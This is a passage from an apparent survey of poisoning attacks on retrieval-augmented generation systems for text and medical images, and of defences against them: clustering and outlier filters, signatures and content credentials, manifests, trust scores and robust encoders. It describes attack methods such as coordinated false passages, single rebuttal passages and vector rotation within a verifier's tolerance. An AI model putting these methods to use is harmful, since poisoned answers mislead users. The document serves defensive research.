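RAGSentinel stopped the most attacks, but TrustRAG produced more correct answers both with and without an attack. RAGSentinel probably loses accuracy because it discards half the documents even when all of them are genuine. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 on HotpotQA, accuracy without an attack fell from 76% to 61%. RAGSentinel takes about one second per question, compared with half a second without a defence and about three seconds for RobustRAG.

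Like the voting methods, RAGSentinel relies on most of the retrieved documents being clean. Attacks succeeded less than 14% of the time when two of the ten documents were poisoned, but with four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

Quan and colleagues prove that the filter keeps only genuine documents when poisoned documents are in the minority, genuine documents shift the encoder in similar directions, and every poisoned document differs from every genuine one by a minimum angle. The proof also requires numerical margins that are hard to meet. With one poisoned document among ten, these margins require its shift to be at least 12.5 times as far from the centre of the genuine shifts as the two most different genuine shifts are from each other. An operator can't check this for a real question without knowing which document is poisoned. The experiments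 are therefore better evidence for the filter than the proof is.

Attackers who knew the algorithm but had no access to the encoder did only slightly better, raising their success on HotpotQA from 8% to at most 11%. The default encoder in the tests was BGE-M3, a public model, so an attacker might guess it and test documents against it, a case Quan and colleagues leave open.

### Poisoned X-rays that look typical

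An outlier filter can't remove poison that looks more typical than the genuine items. M3Att, the attack on medical stores, places each of its 40 poisoned images near the centre of a cluster. An image there is more similar, on average, to the cluster's members than most members are to one another, so a filter would remove many genuine X-rays before the poisoned ones.

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested several filters on the IU-XRay collection, with CLIP as the retriever. The table shows how often at least one poisoned item appeared in the results.

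| Filter | Ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 60.7% | 75.9% |
| Anomaly detection | 29.6% | 62.4% | 74.1% |
| High-score truncation | 25.2% | 58.9% | 70.4% |
| Low-score thresholding | 32.6% | 58.9% | 73.2% |
| Image clustering | 30.9% | 57.9% | 72.9% |
| Text clustering | 33.3% | 61.8% | 75.9% |
| Image-text match | 29.9% | 50.8% | 57.9% |

Anomaly detection removes items that are unlike the other top results. Low-score thresholding removes items that are too far from the query, but poison in the middle of a cluster is rarely that far away. High-score truncation removes items that are suspiciously close to the query. Truncation reduced how often poison ranked first by about a quarter, but had little effect on how often it reached the top five, because genuine X-rays also lie very close to the query.

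*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar test for text in its defence, RAGuard. The test's threshold comes from randomly chosen texts in the store, for example the level that 2.5% of them exceed. In a store of 2.7 million texts, about 67,000 would exceed it, so the rule, applied literally, would reject nearly everything a retriever returns, poisoned or not. A threshold of this kind should come from documents relevant to the question.

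The clustering filters assume that poisoned items either group together or sit apart from the rest, so they remove unusually dense clusters and sparse ones from the whole store. They failed against M3Att because it puts only one poisoned image in each cluster, so that image is neither isolated nor grouped with other poisoned images.

Checking whether each image matched its text worked best, although the same kind of check caught none of the poisoned pairs made by Ha and colleagues. Moving an X-ray's embedding towards the centre of a cluster may weaken its match with its own report. Even with this check, a poisoned item reached the top five for more than half the queries. These figures cover only retrieval, so they don't show how many answers each filter would have corrected.

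### Removing the group that agrees

If an attacker inserts several items for one question, those items can make up a majority of the results. Li, Guo and Xu (2027) measured how often this happens with text in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*. For each of 1,000 questions, they wrote three passages that support the same false answer in different words. They ran the test with four retrieval seeds, and the retriever returned five passages each time. The five included at least one poisoned passage in 94.1% of cases and all three, a majority, in 52.9%.

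The setup helped the attacker by placing the poisoned passages directly in a pool of 50 candidates. When the passages had to be retrieved from the full store instead, at least one reached the top five in 76.6% of cases, and they formed a majority in 19.9%.

In the easier setup, simplified versions of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which vote or look for consistent answers, reduced attack success only from 57.6% to 51.2%. They also lowered accuracy without an attack from 32.8% to 21.6%. The attack success rates count only cases where the retriever returned poison. The defences worked fairly well when one poisoned passage was retrieved, holding attack success to 22.8%, but it rose to 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. Two poisoned passages out of five can determine the answer if the other three are irrelevant or lead to different answers.

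The paper's own defence, CoordGuard, looks for passages that are close both to one another and to the question. It gives each pair the score

W = (similarity of the two passages) × (the lower of their similarities to the question)

The filter links pairs of passages whose score is well above the median for that question, which sorts the linked passages into groups. It then ranks the groups by similarity, relevance and size, and removes the top one. One mode does this whenever a group exists, while the other does it only if the group's score exceeds a threshold set on unpoisoned searches.

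| Defence | Correct, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| TrustRAG, with the model's own knowledge | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| CoordGuard, always filtering | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| CoordGuard, filtering high scores only | 31.5% | 33.1% |

Always applying the filter stops the most attacks but barely distinguishes poisoned queries from clean ones, because the system removed passages for 92% of poisoned queries and 90% of clean ones. At a false-positive rate of about 10%, it acted on only 51% of poisoned queries, and 32.5% of attacks succeeded. Depending on the encoder, a poisoned query scored higher than a clean one in 66% to 74% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance.

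The filter is better than chance at choosing which passages to remove. On queries where it found a group, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 46.9% when the researchers removed the same number of passages at random.

Li and colleagues also tested SeCon-RAG, a defence based on the opposite assumption. It splits the passages into two clusters and keeps the more consistent cluster, which is often the poisoned one in this attack. Attacks succeeded 40.7% of the time against SeCon-RAG and 15.3% against CoordGuard in the same test.

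Stopping an attack doesn't always produce a correct answer. On questions where the attack had worked without a defence, CoordGuard led to the correct answer 21% of the time and to a wrong answer other than the attacker's 61% of the time. Replacing the removed passages with relevant, unpoisoned ones from further down the ranking raised the share of correct answers to 40%. An operator would need some assurance that the replacements were unpoisoned.

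An attacker can't easily escape the filter by varying the argument. When the three passages gave conflicting reasons for the same false answer, the attack success rate on an undefended system rose from 55.8% to 67.8%. Against CoordGuard it stayed at about 15%, because passages that all discuss the subject of the question remain close together. For the same reason, the filter may also remove genuine passages on that subject.

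### Searching more widely before pruning

Removing a group from five passages may leave the model with too little evidence, so *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) retrieves ten documents. It first removes near-duplicates (cosine similarity of at least 0.98) and groups the rest by distance. It then removes at most one group, choosing the group of three or more documents that best combines relevance, size and compactness.

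For each question, the system adjusts the cut-off for grouping documents. In one example, five poisoned documents about the goalkeeper Peter Schmeichel falsely said that a football statistics organisation had voted him the world's best defender. Each was 0.32 to 0.36 from its nearest neighbour, while the other five were 0.61 to 0.95 from theirs. The system put the cut-off in the middle of the largest gap between these distances, at 0.49, so the poisoned documents formed a group and the others stayed separate.

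With five poisoned documents per question and Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), GuardRAG reduced attack success from between 77% and 87% to between 2% and 8%, depending on the dataset. A separate test with three poisoned documents on HotpotQA shows what each step contributed:

| System | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five documents, no filter | 76% | 22% |
| Ten documents, no filter | 74% | 26% |
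| Five documents, clustering and pruning | 8% | 60% |
| Ten documents, all steps | 3% | 86% |

Clustering and pruning stopped most of the attacks, and the wider search found evidence to replace what this filtering removed. Without the filtering, the wider search helped very little.

An attacker who knew the defence could weaken it. Splitting five poisoned passages into two different groups succeeded only 6% of the time. But when the attacker wrote 15 candidates and used feedback from the defence to choose five that were less alike, the attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without a defence.

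### A single poisoned document

Coordination filters are weak against an attacker who inserts only one document. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) uses a single passage of at most 100 words that names the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. In one example, about a television season with 23 episodes, the poisoned passage gives the number as 24 and attributes the figure of 23 to summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode.

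Averaged over six models and three datasets, this attack succeeded 76% of the time without a defence, 44% with TrustRAG and 18% with RobustRAG. Against a single document that merely stated the false answer, TrustRAG reduced success only from 53% to 50%. TrustRAG's clustering step detects groups of poisoned documents, and a single document does not form a group. RobustRAG does better because one document can change only one vote.

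GuardRAG can't remove a lone document as a group of its own, because it prunes only groups of three or more. If the genuine documents form such a group, it may remove them and leave the poison. CoordGuard has the same weakness in principle. In a test that kept the question and the genuine passages fixed and varied only the number of poisoned passages, it gave these results:

| Poisoned passages retrieved | Success without a defence | Success against CoordGuard |
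|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 8.1% |

Li and colleagues say CoordGuard works less well against a single poisoned passage because a lone passage joins no group. But the attack's success rate still fell by more than half, and removing only genuine passages should have helped the attacker. CoordGuard must often have grouped the poisoned passage with genuine ones and removed them together, which stops the attack but also removes evidence for the correct answer.

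An outlier filter such as RAGSentinel is better suited to catching a single poisoned document, but its main tests don't include DenialRAG. A passage that discusses both the correct answer and the false one may have a less distinctive effect on the encoder than one that mentions only the false answer.

### When genuine sources repeat one another

News sites reprint the same agency report, and encyclopedias often describe a place in almost the same words. To test how GuardRAG handles such repetition, Jiao and colleagues added copies or paraphrases of correct passages to unpoisoned search results. Accuracy stayed at 90% with near-identical copies, because the duplicate step keeps one of them. With paraphrases, accuracy fell to 72%, and GuardRAG removed an average of 3.6 documents per question as a suspicious group.

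In one of their attack examples, a user asks which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, and the retriever returns five poisoned documents, four correct ones and a page of apartment listings. Two of the correct documents are closer to each other than any two of the poisoned ones, because both describe the borough in nearly the same words. The system groups all the correct and poisoned documents together and deletes them, leaving only the apartment listings. The model still answers correctly, presumably because it learned the fact in training, but it couldn't do so for a fact it hadn't learned.

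CoordGuard has a similar problem. Of the unpoisoned questions where it reduced accuracy, 80% depended on a single source whose passages formed the group it deleted. Near-duplicates accounted for only 1%, so removing duplicates first wouldn't have solved the problem. Always filtering lowered accuracy by 13.6 percentage points on Natural Questions but only 1.6 on HotpotQA.

Repetition among genuine sources can defend against poisoning. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) added correct texts to the stores of five question-answering datasets. On Natural Questions, the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 62% to 11% after a medium-sized addition and to 3% after a large one. The extra texts displaced poisoned ones from the results. A coordination filter could undo part of this benefit by deleting the correct texts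 as a group because they agree.

An outlier filter works better when retrieved items repeat the same information, but it can remove a genuine source that differs for a good reason. For example, if four old articles name a company's former director and one new article names the current one, the filter can remove the new article as an outlier.

### What changes with images

The results for RAGSentinel, CoordGuard and GuardRAG all come from text. The M3Att tests show that simple filters can fail on medical images, but those filters were less elaborate than these three. We can therefore only infer how the newer methods would perform on a multimodal store.

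Coordination filters assume that items close to the same question will also be close to one another. Geometry guarantees this only when the items are very close to the question. If two items each have a cosine similarity of s to the query, their similarity to each other is at least

2s² − 1

When a user searches with a picture, an attacker's copied or optimised pictures may reach a similarity of 0.95 to it, and any two that do must have a similarity of at least 0.80 to each other. When the query is text, a good match with a picture in CLIP may score only 0.35. The formula then gives a negative minimum, so several poisoned pictures could rank high without resembling one another. A coordination filter therefore has more to detect in picture search, but genuine photographs that closely match the user's picture must also be close to one another.

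Comparing image embeddings should help against copies of a photograph that an attacker has altered slightly to get past a hash filter. GuardRAG's near-duplicate step, if applied to images, should keep only one copy. That copy could still do harm, as single copies did in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Like a hash filter, the step could also delete genuine entries that share a photograph, unless it compared the texts as well.

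An outlier filter might expose a universal hub. The attacker has moved the hub's embedding away from those of ordinary pictures, so it could stand out among the retrieved pictures even though it ranks first. A hub aimed at one subject and made from a picture of it would probably be harder to find.

Neither kind of filter seems likely to catch an edited photograph from image embeddings alone, since an edit such as repainting a pub's downspouts barely changes the embedding. RAGSentinel's method might do better with a vision-language model as the encoder, because the model would process each picture together with the question. If the question were about the downspouts, the embeddings of the edited and genuine pictures could then differ more. But the method would still need several genuine pictures of the pub, and its results on text don't show whether the difference would be large enough to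 detect.

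## Checking where an item came from

A provenance check tests where an item came from and whether anyone has altered it, whatever the item shows. It therefore needs only the item itself, whereas a filter that compares retrieved pictures needs several genuine pictures of the same subject, such as a particular pub.

A provenance check can show who supplied an item, or that its bytes haven't changed since someone recorded them. The operator or a group of experts must separately judge how far to trust the supplier. Neither step shows that the content is true. For example, a museum can upload its own unaltered photograph with the wrong date because a curator made a mistake.

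### Hashes, signatures and content credentials

An operator who records a picture's cryptographic hash when approving it can detect any later change to the file. But an attacker who can replace both the picture and the recorded hash will go undetected. A digital signature prevents this. The publisher signs with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. To cover many files at once, the publisher lists their hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest.

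Pictures can also carry provenance records under C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record, called content credentials, to the picture. The record can list the device or program that produced the picture and any later edits, and a hash ties the record to the picture.

Suppose an attacker edits a photograph that has such a record, changing the pub's red downspouts to black. The hash no longer matches, so the check fails. But the attacker can delete the record, and the picture then looks like the many genuine photographs that never had one. An operator who rejected every picture without a record would stop this attack but exclude most of the photographs on the web. The attacker might also display the edited picture on a screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its output, which would produce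 a false picture with a valid record.

Content credentials don't cover a caption that the store keeps in a separate field. A genuine photograph with a false caption therefore passes the check, so an attacker can make dirty-label poison by copying someone else's picture with its credentials intact and giving it a false caption. To detect a changed caption, the operator has to sign the picture and the caption together. A system that shrinks or recompresses pictures must check the credentials before doing so, because either step changes the bytes.

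### Poison with a valid signature

The measurements of signed stores come from text systems. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) ran a complete question-answering system offline on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. Such a device can receive its knowledge in packs that contain texts, their embeddings and a signed manifest.

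One study compared two verifiers. The simpler one accepts a pack if it was signed with any trusted key and all the hashes match. The stricter one also checks that the pack is newer than the installed one, that the pack and the key are both still valid, and that the embeddings are compatible with the installed encoder.

| Pack | Signature and hashes | Stricter verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Signed with an unknown key | rejected | rejected |
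| One passage modified | rejected | rejected |
| Search index from another build | rejected | rejected |
| Older version | accepted | rejected |
| Current version issued again | accepted | rejected |
| Past its expiry date | accepted | rejected |
| Made for another encoder | accepted | rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key | accepted | rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key, but naming the current one | accepted | rejected |
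| Poisoned, with a valid signature | accepted | accepted |

An older pack matters for poisoning because it could bring back an item that the operator has since deleted. The extra checks added almost no time, with a median verification time of 4.55 milliseconds compared with 4.53 for the simpler verifier. But they are easy to get wrong. The researchers' first version accepted the pack that named the current key, because it verified the signature with one key and checked whether a different key had been revoked.

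The poisoned pack contained five false passages for each of 30 questions that the model had answered correctly. With the pack added, the model answered none of them correctly. It gave the attacker's answer to 14 and declined to answer 15, so the attack made the system less useful even where it didn't mislead anyone. One check tested whether the answer appears in a retrieved passage, and another tested whether a passage supports it. Together they stopped only one of the 14 false answers, because the false passages supported the others.

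With 30 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the attacker's success rate runs from about 30% to 64%. The setting was also easy for the attacker, since five insertions competed for three places. Neither limitation affects the result for the verifiers, because the attacker had signed the pack with the publisher's stolen key and the signature was therefore valid. The signature would also be valid if an honest publisher collected a poisoned web page and signed it without reading it. This is the more likely route into a knowledge base built from public pages.

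### Signed text with the wrong vector

A pack that includes embeddings has another weakness, because the retriever ranks entries by their stored vectors, while a human reviewer can read only the text. An attacker who controls both can pair harmless text with a vector that makes it rank first for an unrelated question. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) examined this weakness. The signature covers both the text and the vector, but it doesn't show that the encoder would produce that vector from that text.

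The obvious test is to recompute the item's embedding and compare it with the stored one. The two rarely match exactly because different processors round differently, and a faster, 8-bit version of the encoder can deviate much more. Verifiers therefore accept any vector whose cosine similarity to the recomputed one is at least a threshold τ, so an attacker can rotate the stored vector by up to arccos τ and still pass.

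Whether that is enough depends on the question's margin:

margin = angle from the question to its best wrong entry − angle from the question to the correct entry

The attacker can put the wrong entry first if the margin is smaller than arccos τ. Suppose the correct entry is 40° from the question and the best wrong entry is 45° from it, so the margin is 5°. With a threshold of 0.999, the attacker can turn the wrong entry by up to 2.6°, to 42.4°, and it stays second. With a threshold of 0.99, the attacker can turn it by up to 8.1°, to 36.9°, and it comes first.

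An operator can therefore measure the exposure by computing the margins of typical questions, without attacking anything. The table gives these margins for several thousand questions about Wikipedia passages for which the correct passage normally ranked first. In the last two columns, the attacker knows other questions about the same passage but not the user's wording.

| Threshold τ | Allowed angle | BGE-M3 | MiniLM | BGE-M3, wording unknown | MiniLM, wording unknown |
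|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 (rounding only) | 0.04° | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.904 (8-bit encoder) | 25.3° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% | 44.0% |

These are shares of questions for which some wrong entry could take first place, and that entry may be harmless. Getting one particular text retrieved is harder. In a test on the Raspberry Pi, the attacker added a note saying that the requested information was not available, and tried to get it into the top three results for 100 questions. With no check on the vectors, the note reached the top three every time. With a threshold of 0.999, it did so for 2% of questions, and correct answers fell from 75% to 74%. With a threshold of 0.904, it did so for 94%, and correct answers fell to 39%. A tight threshold protected well against this attack,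 but the margins suggest that it would be less safe against an attacker who only needs some wrong passage to be retrieved.

Vector databases often compress embeddings to save space, so a verifier that compares stored vectors with freshly computed ones must also tolerate compression error. Across five text collections, this tolerance exposed 2% to 15% of questions to attack at 8 bits per coordinate, 55% to 89% at 4 bits, and practically all of them under the two strongest forms of compression. In an attack on a collection of 57,638 documents whose embeddings were compressed in one of those two ways, all 60 altered vectors passed the check, and the attacker's document ranked first for a quarter of the targeted questions.

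The safest remedy is for the operator to discard the supplied embeddings and compute them all again, which requires embedding the store once. On the Raspberry Pi, the small MiniLM encoder took 73 seconds to embed a store of 950 passages, and the larger BGE-M3 took about half an hour.

For compressed stores, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose comparing the compressed codes. The verifier compresses its own embedding and checks that the stored code matches at every coordinate, allowing the neighbouring code only where its value is so close to a rounding boundary that correct computation could produce either. It then overwrites the stored codes with its own. The check accepted every unaltered vector in their samples and caught all 60 altered ones. Overwriting the codes without checking them would protect retrieval equally well but would not reveal tampering. Both authors work for securagen.ai,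 which develops commercial software in this area, though they have released their code and data.

The same argument applies to multimodal stores, which also keep each vector apart from the picture it represents. Signing both doesn't show that they belong together. Control of the vectors would also make some attacks on pictures easier. In the hub experiments, pixel changes moved a photograph's vector only part of the way to the centre of the captions. An attacker who can write the vector can set it to the exact centre without changing any pixels. The picture stays genuine, so a forgery detector finds nothing, and any valid content credentials remain valid.

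The ImageBind figures from those experiments suggest how large a tolerance would be dangerous. A picture and an unrelated caption had an average similarity of 0.014, an angle of about 89°. Turning the picture's vector 25.3° towards the caption would raise the similarity to about 0.44, well above the 0.311 of a typical correct pair. Turning it 2.6° would raise it only to about 0.06. But the most similar wrong pictures start much closer, so even small tolerances would expose some questions. Operators would have to measure the margins for their own encoder and collection.

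Recomputing a vector also requires the original picture, resized and cropped the same way as before. A store that keeps only thumbnails can't reproduce a vector made from the full picture.

### Admitting only listed documents

An operator can also keep a manifest of approved documents and ignore everything else. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested this on official guidance to the UK building regulations. False values matter there because a wrong width for an escape stair looks just like a right one.

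With five passages inserted per question, the undefended system gave the attacker's value instead of the correct one for 33 of 150 questions. About six in ten answers lacked the correct value, whether or not they gave the attacker's. The defence compared the source and hash of each retrieved passage with the manifest and withheld passages from unlisted documents. In the main configuration, this caused no measurable loss of accuracy on an unpoisoned store. The limit for an acceptable loss was 5 percentage points, and the results ruled out a loss greater than 4.6. In another configuration, accuracy fell by 32 points.

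The filter withheld the text of poisoned documents, but their content could still reach the generator by another route. During indexing, LightRAG, the program that He used, has a language model read every document, extract entities and the relations between them, and write descriptions of both. The system later gives these descriptions to the generator along with the passages. The poisoned documents had already contributed to the descriptions before the filter withheld their text, and the filter couldn't check the descriptions because they carry no record of the documents they came from.

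In one test, a genuine amendment to the guidance was left off the manifest, and the filter withheld its passages as intended. Accuracy hardly changed, because in 14 of the 16 measurable cases the amendment's wording still reached the generator through the descriptions.

The same leak hid a drawback of a strict manifest. If the operator closed the leak, the system couldn't use a new amendment until someone had registered it. Admitting unregistered amendments would be worse. When the attacker inserted invented amendment notices for 2026, the system repeated them in all 18 answers. As with the repainted pub, a record of where each notice came from can show which change is real when the content alone doesn't.

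It is hard to say how much harm poison did through the descriptions alone, because the thesis counts an attack as successful only if the correct value is missing from the answer. An answer that gives both the correct and the poisoned value doesn't count. Low success rates under the full defence are also hard to interpret. Six of the seven combinations of defensive layers met the target, but four of those six included a check on the finished answer and met it by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions.

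Operators should check documents before indexing, as the thesis recommends, so that unlisted ones never influence a description. Where a model captions every picture on arrival, as in one of the multimodal systems that the picture-editing attack targeted, the check should reject unlisted pictures before the model captions them. Cleaning up takes more than deleting the poisoned item, because the operator also has to find and regenerate everything that a model derived from it.

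### Giving trusted sources more weight

A manifest divides sources into approved and unapproved ones. Many stores need something in between, since an unknown contributor may be right. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, give each retrieved text a trust score:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Each component lies between 0 and 1. Provenance is 1 for an approved source, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0.1 for one tagged as poisoned. Consistency measures how many words the text shares with the other retrieved texts, and relevance is the retriever's own score. The system drops any text that scores below 0.35.

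| Source | Provenance | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Unknown | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.775 |
| Tagged as poisoned | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.595 |
| No credit at all (not used in the tests) | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

A text from an approved source always survives, even if it agrees with nothing else and hardly fits the question. This protects a correct text that contradicts the others, but it also protects anything false that gets into an approved source. A low provenance score alone can't remove a text. A text with no credit for its source still scores 0.55 if it does perfectly on relevance and consistency, and about 0.64 on each is enough to pass. A text tagged as poisoned needs only about 0.56 on each. Attackers can raise relevance by repeating the question, and consistency by inserting several texts that agree.

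Raising the cut-off to 0.60 would remove every tagged text, but approved texts would then need some points from the other components to pass. If the cut-off stayed at 0.35, provenance would need a weight above 0.65 to ensure that a text with no credit for its source always failed.

The score is the second of three stages. The first screens for suspicious texts as they enter the store. In the third, three language models from different companies read the surviving texts and vote on the answer. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with five poisoned texts for each of 100 questions.

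| Question set and attack | No defence | All three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, original PoisonedRAG | 79% | 1% |
| HotpotQA, original PoisonedRAG | 89% | 10% |
| Natural Questions, reformatted poison | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA, reformatted poison | 86% | 85% |

The fall from 79% to 1% is almost no evidence of how well the trust score works, because the original attack puts the exact question in front of every false text and the screen at the entrance checks for that. An attacker who left out the question and chose an ordinary title got all 500 texts past the screen without changing the false passages. The other two stages then didn't reduce attack success on either question set.

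They failed even though the researchers had tagged the poisoned texts. The tags gave genuine texts a trust-score lead of 0.18 (genuine texts counted as unknown, not approved). A poisoned text makes up that lead if its consistency score is about 0.51 higher, or less if it is also more relevant. In a separate test with four poisoned texts among five, a poisoned text had the highest trust score for 32% of Natural Questions and 63% of HotpotQA questions. Sometimes the models disagreed and the system discarded the least trusted third of the texts, which could be the genuine evidence. Mohanty and colleagues call the assumption behind the tags unrealistic, since an operator who could label poisoned texts on arrival would have little need for the rest of the defence.

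A real system would do better to check provenance before it measures consistency, so that untrusted texts can't count as support for one another. It could also give the generator information about each entry's source. A thesis by He cites an experiment in which credibility labels on the entries reduced the success rate of an attack on graph-based retrieval from 89.2% to 45.7%. The remaining attacks worked because the generator still read the poisoned entries after they were labelled.

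Any weighting also needs someone to decide which sources deserve trust. *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026), which is unrelated to the clustering defence of the same name, gives this task to a committee of experts. The members score each document before the system uses it, and cryptographic methods combine the scores without revealing individual votes. Anyone can later verify the total and the ranking based on it. The design assumes that enough members are honest, and the paper states that a high score shows endorsement, not that the content is correct. The design would suit clinical guidelines better than a store of millions of web pictures, which no committee could review.

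### Judging text and pictures separately

In a multimodal entry, the text can be reliable and the picture false, or the other way round. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) introduces QIMG-7, a test for this, and a defence that selects which part of the evidence to use.

QIMG-7 contains 110 factual questions that need answers several sentences long. Each appears in 16 versions, which pair genuine or false text with a genuine picture or one of seven kinds of manipulated picture. The test gives this evidence directly to the model, so it measures what happens after retrieval, not how often an attacker could get the evidence retrieved. A judging model compares each answer with genuine evidence and scores it from 0 to 1.

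The defence has the generator answer three times: from its own knowledge, from the text alone, and from the text and picture together. Another call to the model then rates how reliable the evidence is. In the best-scoring version, Field-Selector, the system uses the answer from the model's own knowledge whenever the text looks weak, suspicious or contradictory. Otherwise it uses whichever of the three answers the model picks.

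| Method | Genuine text | False text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.766 |
| Text only | 0.920 | 0.430 | 0.675 |
| Text and picture | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.699 |
| TextTrust | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.800 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 | 0.816 |

TextTrust is a simpler method that rates the text without using the picture. It scored 1.5 points lower than Field-Selector on average, a difference that could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 3.6 points). Using the picture therefore brought no clear overall benefit, although Field-Selector did better when the text was genuine.

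Neither method has a record of how reliable a source is. The model has to infer reliability from titles, web addresses, text and the picture's caption, with no signature to verify and no list of approved sources. This makes the system closer to a fact-check by the model than to a provenance check, and it depends on the model's judgement. Field-Selector raised the average score with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With Llama 3.2 11B, it lowered the score on false text from 0.376 to 0.255, which left the average slightly below that of using text and picture together.

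Field-Selector succeeds with false text almost entirely by ignoring the evidence and using the model's own knowledge instead, which it did in 98.9% of those cases. This works when the model can already answer most questions without the evidence, as it could here, but it would not work for questions about the settings of a company's own machines, because the model has no knowledge of them.

The next table describes the seven manipulations. The scores come from cases where the text was also false, so they don't isolate the effect of the picture.

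| Manipulation | What changes | Text and picture | Field-Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption flip | A false caption accompanies the original picture | 0.466 | 0.740 |
| Entity swap | A picture from another question replaces the original | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| Semantic rewrite | An edit makes the scene or subject misleading | 0.505 | 0.768 |
| Typography | A false claim appears as lettering in the picture | 0.507 | 0.763 |
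| Adversarial patch | A small patch suggests a false subject | 0.476 | 0.750 |
| Image blend | Part of another picture appears in this one | 0.536 | 0.756 |
| Style transfer | The picture takes on another picture's style | 0.481 | 0.743 |

When the text was genuine, manipulated pictures changed the average score by at most 2.6 points, both in the undefended system and in the defences that considered pictures. False text with a genuine picture lowered it by 9 to 42 points. The pictures had little effect here because the questions came from collections of text-only prompts, where the text could usually supply the whole answer. The picture-editing attack did far more harm because the answer was visible only in the picture.

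Eletter and colleagues also never show the picture to the model that rates the evidence. That model reads only the caption, the title and the page address, and the picture can affect its rating only through the answer that the generator wrote after seeing it. If the text doesn't mention the pub's downspouts, the model would have almost no basis for rating down an edited photograph with an accurate caption. Content credentials could supply some of the missing information if the original photograph had them and the operator treated their absence as a reason for doubt.

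## Training the retriever and the answering model to resist poison

An operator can train the encoder so that pixel changes no longer make a picture similar to a question, or train the generator to disregard retrieved entries that don't help answer the question. Neither kind of training requires content credentials, which most pictures on the web lack, or information about the pictures' contributors, which operators often don't have.

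### Encoders that ignore small pixel changes

Making the encoder less sensitive to small, coordinated pixel changes should lower the rank of pictures optimised to be retrieved much more than that of genuine entries, which rank high because of their content.

Researchers first did this to protect models that receive altered pictures directly. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced FARE, a method of retraining the image encoder. For each training picture x, the method finds the small change δ that moves the embedding furthest, then adjusts the encoder E to reduce the movement:

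minimise, over E, the largest value of ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖², with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here E₀ is the original encoder. Because unaltered pictures keep roughly their original embeddings, a generator built for ordinary CLIP can use the new encoder. Altered pictures made the vision-language model LLaVA output the attacker's text when it used ordinary CLIP, but with FARE it described them much as it described the originals. TeCoA, an earlier method, also resisted the attack but led to worse captions even for unaltered pictures. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) makes the text encoder robust as well and tests it on searches with altered queries. Similar training might also help against an attacker who alters a store's entries instead of the queries.

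### How DSPrompt trains a retriever

*DSPrompt*, published in August 2026, applies this idea to poisoned stores. The encoder's own parameters stay fixed. At each layer, the method inserts a few trainable vectors, called soft prompts, alongside the vectors that represent the words or parts of the picture. The layer processes them all together, so the prompts influence the others. The encoder then drops them and inserts new ones at the next layer. With L layers, layer ℓ receives

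m = 2^(⌈3ℓ/L⌉ − 1) prompts

This gives one prompt per layer in the first third of the encoder, two in the middle third and four in the last, where the encoder does most of its matching of pictures and texts. The prompts increase the number of parameters by less than 1%.

Training uses 5,000 queries and alternates between an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop creates two poisoned entries for each query. It tries a set of texts that combine a description with a false answer or a refusal, and keeps the text that the current encoder ranks highest. It then optimises the accompanying picture for 20 steps. Together, these steps look for

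the text t and change δ that maximise s_θ(q, (x + δ, t)), with |δᵢ| ≤ 0.05

where θ stands for the prompts and s_θ is the cosine similarity computed with them.

The outer loop adjusts the prompts to reduce a loss with three parts:

L(θ) = L_rank + 0.5 L_reverse + L_anchor

The ranking loss for a query q is

L_rank = −log [exp(s_θ(q, d)/τ) / (exp(s_θ(q, d)/τ) + Σ exp(s_θ(q, n)/τ))]

Here d is a clean entry for the query, and the sum covers the two poisoned entries and the clean entries that belong to other queries in the batch. The constant τ is 0.07, so small differences in similarity matter. In one of the paper's tests, the average similarity was 0.67 for clean entries and 0.68 for poisoned ones before training, and 0.64 and 0.53 after. If a single poisoned entry were the only competitor, these averages would give a loss of 0.77 before training and 0.19 after.

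The reverse loss requires each clean entry to be closer to its own query than to the other queries. It discourages hubs, as normalisation does, but covers only the clean entries. The anchor is

L_anchor = Σ ‖E_θ(x) − E₀(x)‖², summed over clean queries and entries and averaged over the batch

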